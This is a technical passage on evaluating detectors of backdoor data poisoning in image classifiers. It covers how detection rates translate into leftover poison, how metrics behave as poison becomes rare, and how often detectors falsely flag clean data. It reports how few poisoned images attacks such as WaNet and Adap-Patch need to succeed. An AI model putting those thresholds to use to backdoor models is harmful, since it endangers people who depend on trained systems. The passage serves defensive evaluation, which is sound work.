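The amount of residual poison follows from the detector's two rates. In a training set of N samples with a poison rate of r, there are rN poison samples and (1 − r)N clean ones. The detector leaves behind rN(1 − TPR) of the poison and (1 − r)N(1 − FPR) of the clean samples, so the new poison rate is

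r(1 − TPR) / [r(1 − TPR) + (1 − r)(1 − FPR)]

It is easier to see what this means in terms of odds, the number of poison samples per clean sample:

new odds = old odds × (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

False alarms remove clean samples, which makes the remaining poison more concentrated. If a detector removes the same share of poison and clean samples, the poison rate doesn't change, although fewer poison samples remain. A detector with a TPR of 90% reduces the ratio of poison to clean samples to a tenth of its original value if its FPR is zero, but only to a fifth if its FPR is 50%.

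The table applies this to three of Qi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. The frequency detector's FPR for Adap-Patch is an assumption based on the 10.8% measured for WaNet, because the detector's score for a clean image does not depend on the attack.

| Attack and detector | Poison images before | TPR | FPR | Poison images left | New poison rate | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
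| WaNet, spectral signatures | 2,500 | 87.2% | 48.0% | 320 | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| All-to-all attack, confusion training | 500 | 86.6% | not given | 67 | at least 0.14% | 5.7% |
| Adap-Patch, frequency detector | 150 | 65.3% | about 11% | 52 | 0.12% | 98.5% |

Adap-Patch has the least poison left but by far the highest ASR. The detector removed almost two thirds of its poison but lowered the ASR only from 100% to 98.5%. Spectral signatures left six times as many WaNet images as Adap-Patch images, yet the WaNet attack failed.

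These outcomes are consistent with how much poisoned data each attack needs. The lowest level at which Qi and colleagues ran WaNet was 1,000 images, or 2% of the data, and the WaNet images here are below that in both number and share. About 50 images are evidently enough for Adap-Patch.

The WaNet result also gives a small hint that ASR depends more on the number of poison images than on their share of the data. In Hou and colleagues' experiments without filtering, WaNet had an ASR of 3.9% with 250 poison images (0.5%) and 28.6% with 500 (1%). The 320 images left after filtering fall between those counts, but their 1.3% share is higher than both earlier shares. The ASR of 3.6% is therefore closer to what we would expect from the count.

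Cover samples could also explain the low ASR. Qi and colleagues' WaNet attack started with two cover samples for each poison image. If spectral signatures kept about half of the cover samples, as it did with clean images in general, there would be about eight for each remaining poison image. The frequency detector doesn't use labels, so it should remove similar shares of Adap-Patch's poison and cover samples, which would leave the ratio between them about the same.

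The poison that a detector misses may also be unrepresentative. If the detector catches the images with the clearest trigger, the rest may be less effective than the same number chosen at random. The residual poison rate therefore helps explain a result, but it cannot replace retraining.

#### Removing the attack can damage the model

A low ASR after retraining is not enough if the detector has also removed too much clean data. Spectral signatures stopped WaNet by discarding about half of the training set. Hou and colleagues used IBD-PSC to filter CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 10% and then retrained, with these results:

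| Attack | Images removed | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7,985 | 0.5% | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| WaNet | 9,119 | 0.2% | 94.8% | 87.8% |
| BATT | 8,536 | 0.9% | 93.9% | 86.0% |

The detector found nearly all of the 5,000 poison images in each case, and all three attacks failed after retraining. But it also removed about 3,000 to 4,100 clean images, and the retrained models were 3.6 to 7.9 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the poisoned models.

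#### How high does the TPR have to be?

Suppose that a dirty-label patch needs 25 images, the number that gave an ASR of 88.1% in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, and that WaNet needs 1,000. If only the count matters, the detector has to exceed the following TPRs to leave fewer than that:

| Poison rate on CIFAR-10 | Poison images | TPR needed for the patch | TPR needed for WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
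| 0.1% | 50 | 50% | attack already fails |
| 0.3% | 150 | 83.3% | attack already fails |
| 1% | 500 | 95% | attack already fails |
| 5% | 2,500 | 99% | 60% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 99.5% | 80% |

The required TPR could be higher than these values, especially for the patch, which might work with fewer than 25 images. An attack also doesn't stop working at one exact number of poisoned images, so a TPR just above these values could still leave a partial backdoor.

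If the share of poison matters more than the count, a detector with more false alarms needs a higher TPR. To bring WaNet's poison rate from 5% to below 2%, a detector with no false alarms needs a TPR of about 61%. A detector with the 48.0% FPR of spectral signatures needs about 80%, because removing clean images raises the poison's share of the remaining data.

A fixed cutoff, such as a TPR of 90%, therefore can't separate good detectors from bad ones for every attack. At a poison rate of 5%, a detector with a TPR of 90% would miss 250 poisoned images, which is ten times as many as the patch attack needs to succeed but only a quarter of what WaNet needs.

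## Which scores stay informative when poison samples are rare?

Precision, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve fall as poison becomes rarer, even if the detector works as well as before. The TPR, FPR and AUROC stay the same, but they can make a detector look better than it is when nearly all the data are clean. At very low rates, every score based on the poison samples also has a large random error. With no poison at all, an evaluation can measure only false alarms and the harm they cause.

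### One detector at several poison rates

Suppose a detector finds all the poison in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. At a poison rate of 10%, it flags 5,000 poison images and 450 clean ones, so its precision is 92%. At a rate of 0.1%, it flags 50 poison images and about 500 clean ones, so its precision is 9%. Someone checking the flagged images by hand would look at about ten clean images for each poison one.

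For a poison rate r, the general formula is

precision = r × TPR / [r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR]

The table adds the other common measures. Some of them depend on how the detector ranks the images, so the table assumes that the poison images are spread evenly among the 1% of clean images with the most suspicious scores. The AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against the TPR as the cutoff changes.

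| Measure | 10% poison | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FPR | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 92% | 50% | 23% | 9% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| AUPRC | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

In a real sweep, the detector usually changes too, because it works with a model trained on a different amount of poison. Changes in the first four measures then come from the detector or from chance, while changes in the last three also include the effect of the poison rate itself.

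### Measures that ignore the poison rate

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that the TPR and FPR do not depend on how common the positive class is. This makes them suitable for comparing results across poison rates, but they can stay constant while the number of clean images lost per poison image removed changes. An FPR of 1% means losing about 500 clean images at every rate in the table, which is easier to justify when the detector removes 5,000 poison images than when it removes 50.

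The AUROC has the same problem. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, simulates a rare-class classifier whose AUROC is 0.95 but whose average precision (a common estimate of the AUPRC) is only 0.32. A reader who saw only the AUROC might expect most alarms to be correct.

Two detectors can also have the same AUROC but very different errors. Suppose detector A spreads the poison evenly among the most suspicious 10% of clean images, while detector B ranks 90% of the poison above every clean image and the other 10% at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at an FPR of 1%, A finds 10% of the poison and B finds 90%.

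At a poison rate of 0.1%, B is probably the better choice, since it misses only about five poisoned images and removes hardly any clean ones. At 10%, it misses about 500, far more than an attacker needs to implant a corner-patch backdoor. A can remove all the poison at that rate if the defender accepts losing 4,500 clean images.

The TPR at a fixed low FPR shows this difference, but the result depends on the FPR chosen. In the table, the detector finds 100% of the poison at an FPR of 1% but only 10% at 0.1%. For a dataset with 50 poison images, an FPR of 0.1% is arguably the more relevant limit, because it allows about one false alarm for each poison image. A study that reports only the TPR at a 1% FPR could make the detector look perfect in a sweep down to 0.1% poison.

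### Measures that fall with the poison rate

In the table, the detector finds every poison image at every rate, so the drop in precision from 92% to 9% does not mean that low-rate attacks evade it.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a high precision at a 10% poison rate will hold at lower rates. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) warns that precision and F1 are too optimistic when the rare class is more common in the test data than in real use, and suggests adjusting precision to the real proportions. This is easiest with odds:

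poison per clean sample among those flagged = poison per clean sample in the dataset × TPR / FPR

HARVEY's precision for the patch attack was about 56% at a 10% poison rate. With the same TPR and FPR, it would be about 3% at a rate of 0.3%.

For run-time detectors, precision depends on the fraction of inputs that carry the trigger. The poison rate of the training set affects precision only by changing the model. Suppose a run-time detector has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 10%. With equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs, its precision is 91%. If only one input in 1,000 carries the trigger, its precision is about 1%.

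F1 combines precision with the TPR, so it also falls when poison is rare. A drop in F1 is harder to interpret because it can come from more missed poison, more false alarms or a lower poison rate. In the table, an F1 of 0.67 comes from a detector that finds every poison sample.

The AUPRC should be compared with a baseline that changes with the poison rate. *Metrics reloaded* notes that a random classifier's average precision equals the share of positive samples, which here is the poison rate. The AUPRC of the detector in the table falls from 0.92 at a 10% poison rate to 0.09 at 0.1%, but it rises from about nine times the baseline to about 91 times.

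### AUROC or AUPRC?

Many researchers recommend precision-recall curves for rare classes. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that ROC plots can mislead because readers misinterpret specificity, which is one minus the FPR. On CIFAR-10, a detector can raise 500 false alarms and still have a specificity of 99%.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that the AUPRC is generally better for comparing models when one class is rare. They found 424 papers that made the claim, 167 of them without a citation. In their analysis, both areas depend on the FPR at the scores of the positive samples:

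AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − r) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all samples scoring above t]

Here t runs over the scores of the poison samples. The AUROC gives all false alarms equal weight, while the AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking.

For example, with one poison image among 50,000, the average precision rises from 0.5 to 1 if an improved detector moves that image from second place to first. If it moves the image from place 501 to 500, the average precision rises by only 0.000004. The AUROC rises by 0.00002 in both cases.

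McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the AUROC when missed positives are especially harmful, and the AUPRC when false alarms are harmful and only the top of the ranking matters. Both situations occur in poison detection. Someone who can inspect only 100 suspicious images needs the poison at the top of the list, while someone who wants to remove enough poison to stop a patch attack also needs to find the less obvious poisoned images.

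They also show that, under certain assumptions, improving a model's AUPRC favours groups in which positives are more common. If an attacker put 500 poison images in one class and 10 in another, tuning a detector for AUPRC might therefore improve detection mainly in the first class.

AUROC suits a sweep over poison rates because changing the rate does not by itself change the score. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found it mostly flat across six models as the share of positives changed, with small fluctuations when positives were extremely rare. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) gives a formula that predicts how the precision-recall curve shifts with the ratio of positives to negatives. A researcher could therefore use the ROC curve from one experiment to calculate precision at any poison rate, as long as the detector stays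 the same.

### When the defender sets the number of removals

All this assumes that the number of samples flagged, and so the number of false alarms, depends on the detector's scores. The algorithm in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* instead removes a fixed number of samples from each class, 1.5 times an assumed upper limit on the number of poison samples.

Even a perfect ranking then gives low precision. If the limit is exactly right and all the poison is in one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the detector removes 15 images for each poison image, so its precision cannot exceed 6.7%. This ceiling is the same at poison rates of 0.1% and 1%, whereas precision normally falls as poison becomes rarer.

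The budget also affects results in the original paper. In one attack on the bird class, 57 of 250 added poison images remained after filtering, a TPR of 77%. With 500, only seven remained, a TPR of 99%. If the budget followed the true number of poison images, the detector removed 3,750 images in the first case and 7,500 in the second. That would have doubled the FPR from 7% to 14%, so the two TPRs do not show how much easier the poison was to recognise. The paper reports the number of poison images left but not the FPR. Accuracy after retraining was almost the same in both cases.

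Qi and colleagues based the budget on the true amount of poison. If a defender instead assumed 500 poison images on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures would remove 750 images from each class at every poison rate. For poison in a single class, the best possible results would be:

| True poison rate | Poison images | Highest possible TPR | Lowest possible FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not defined | 15.0% |
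| 0.1% | 50 | 100% | 14.9% |
| 1% | 500 | 100% | 14.1% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 30% | 14.2% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 15% | 15.0% |

How the FPR changes with the amount of poison depends largely on the poison rate the detector is set to assume. The FPR rises if the detector uses the true rate and hardly changes if it uses a fixed guess, but with a fixed guess the detector can no longer remove most of the poison at high rates.

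Qi and colleagues set other detectors to a fixed FPR. They used 5% for SentiNet on every attack and 10% for STRIP, so only the TPRs of these two methods are informative about their performance. For patch triggers, they also gave SentiNet the patch's location, which a real defender would not know.

### Cutoffs chosen at a different rate

A detector may also use a cutoff that researchers tuned at one poison rate. Suppose the suspicion scores of clean images are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of poison images have the same distribution but with mean 4. The cutoff that gives the fewest errors is 2.55 at a 10% poison rate and 3.73 at 0.1%.

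| Cutoff | Missed at 10% | False alarms at 10% | Missed at 0.1% | False alarms at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 367 | 243 | 4 | 270 |
| 3.73 | 1,962 | 4 | 20 | 5 |

The AUROC is 0.998 in all four cases. If someone tuned the cutoff at a 0.1% poison rate and used it at 10%, the detector would miss 1,962 poison images, more than enough for the WaNet attack to work. Tuning at 10% and testing at 0.1% would produce 270 false alarms and 46 correct ones. These cutoffs give both kinds of error equal weight, but a defender who worried more about missed poison would choose lower ones.

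Setting the cutoff on clean data avoids the need to know the poison rate. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, do this for a run-time detector. The defender chooses a maximum FPR, α, and an acceptable chance, δ, that the true FPR will exceed it. Their guarantee requires

α > √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of clean validation samples. With their default of 1,000 samples and a δ of 5%, the maximum FPR must be above 4.3%. A limit of 1% would take about 18,400 clean samples, and a limit of 0.1% about 1.8 million.

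This formula is conservative. If the defender puts the cutoff above the scores of all her clean samples, about 300 samples are enough for the 1% limit and 3,000 for 0.1%, again with a 5% chance of exceeding the limit. But such a strict cutoff may miss more poison. Low FPRs are therefore hard to guarantee with the few hundred or few thousand clean images that many defences assume.

### How much can 50 poison images show?

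At a poison rate of 0.1%, CIFAR-10 has only 50 poison images. If a detector catches 40, its measured TPR is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The table shows the Wilson interval for the same TPR at other poison rates.

| Poison rate | Caught | 95% interval for the TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 0.3% | 120 of 150 | 73% to 86% |
| 1% | 400 of 500 | 76% to 83% |
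| 10% | 4,000 of 5,000 | 79% to 81% |

A detector that catches all 50 poisoned images could still have a true TPR of only 93%. The FPR estimate is much more precise because there are many more clean images. For an FPR of 1%, the confidence interval extends only about 0.1 percentage points on either side.

These intervals assume that the detector catches or misses each image independently, which is often unrealistic. All the poison images in a run go through the same trained model, so the detector may miss nearly all of them together.

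This effect can be large. In Qi and colleagues' results, activation clustering had an average TPR of 65.6% for the blended-picture attack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.4 percentage points. If the 150 poison images were independent, the standard deviation would be about four points. The reported figures fit two runs in which the detector found about 98% of the poison and one in which it found none, in which case the average would not be close to the result of any run.

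SentiNet's TPR for SIG was 34.0%, with a standard deviation of 57.1 points, which fits one run near 100% and two near 1%. Spectral Signatures also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 33.8 points for CL and 30.4 for Adap-Blend. Confusion training varied much less, with a standard deviation of no more than four points for any attack on CIFAR-10.

#### Why new training runs are not enough

Random variation comes from both the choice of images to poison and the training of the model. Repeating the training on the same poisoned dataset measures only the variation from training.

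The frequency detector's TPR had a standard deviation of zero across the three runs for every attack, including Adap-Patch, where it found 65.3% of 150 poison images. Its classifier does not depend on the newly trained model, but its TPR should still change a little if the attacker poisons different images. So probably either all three runs used the same poison images, or Qi and colleagues ran this detector only once. If the images were the same, the reported standard deviations understate the uncertainty.

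With P different poisonings and S training runs for each, the variance of the average TPR is roughly

(variance between poisonings) / P + (variance between training runs) / (P × S)

More training runs reduce only the second term. For the same computing time, ten poisonings with one run each therefore give a more reliable average than one poisoning with ten runs. If the standard deviation is as large as 46 points, even ten independent runs leave a standard error of about 15 points. In such cases, the individual results are more useful than the average because they show how often the detector fails completely.

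### The lowest point is zero

A sweep that stops at 0.1% leaves out datasets with no poison, the case most defenders hope for. In that case, the TPR and AUROC are undefined, and precision is zero if the detector flags anything. The FPR and the loss of clean accuracy still have a clear meaning.

Qi and colleagues ran eight detectors on clean datasets, then retrained a ResNet18 on the images each detector kept. Without a defence, its accuracy was 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.0% on GTSRB.

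| Detector | CIFAR-10, FPR | CIFAR-10, accuracy lost (points) | GTSRB, FPR | GTSRB, accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | 5.0% | 0.7 | 5.0% | 0.5 |
| STRIP | 10.3% | 1.3 | 11.0% | 0.8 |
| Spectral Signatures | 15.0% | 2.8 | 39.1% | 2.2 |
| Activation clustering | 3.5% | 2.5 | 7.1% | 1.7 |
| Frequency detector | 0.8% | 0.4 | 34.4% | 1.3 |
| SCAn | 2.4% | 1.3 | 2.1% | 0.5 |
| SPECTRE | 7.5% | 2.1 | 3.1% | 1.1 |
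| Confusion training | 2.2% | 1.9 | 3.3% | 0.7 |

Every detector flagged some images, so flagged images alone are not evidence of an attack. The number of flagged images may not indicate one either. Confusion training flagged about 1,100 images in clean CIFAR-10, but only about 650 when the dataset contained 150 corner-patch images.

A detector's FPR on one clean dataset may not predict its FPR on another. The frequency detector flagged less than 1% of CIFAR-10 but more than a third of GTSRB. The amount of trusted data also affects FPR. When confusion training had 250 trusted images instead of 2,000, its FPR on clean CIFAR-10 was 12.5% instead of 2.2%, though accuracy after retraining was almost the same (92.1% against 92.2%).

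The FPR also does not determine how much accuracy the model loses. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering removed about a third as many images as STRIP but lowered accuracy nearly twice as much, probably because it deletes whole groups of similar images from a class, while STRIP's false alarms may be more scattered. The 3.5% that activation clustering removed is about 1,750 images, which would be 35% of a class if they all came from the same one.

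This kind of damage is easy to miss on a dataset with many classes. On clean ImageNet, confusion training had an FPR of 0.1% and caused no measurable loss of overall accuracy, but a detector that deleted one entire class would have scored nearly the same.
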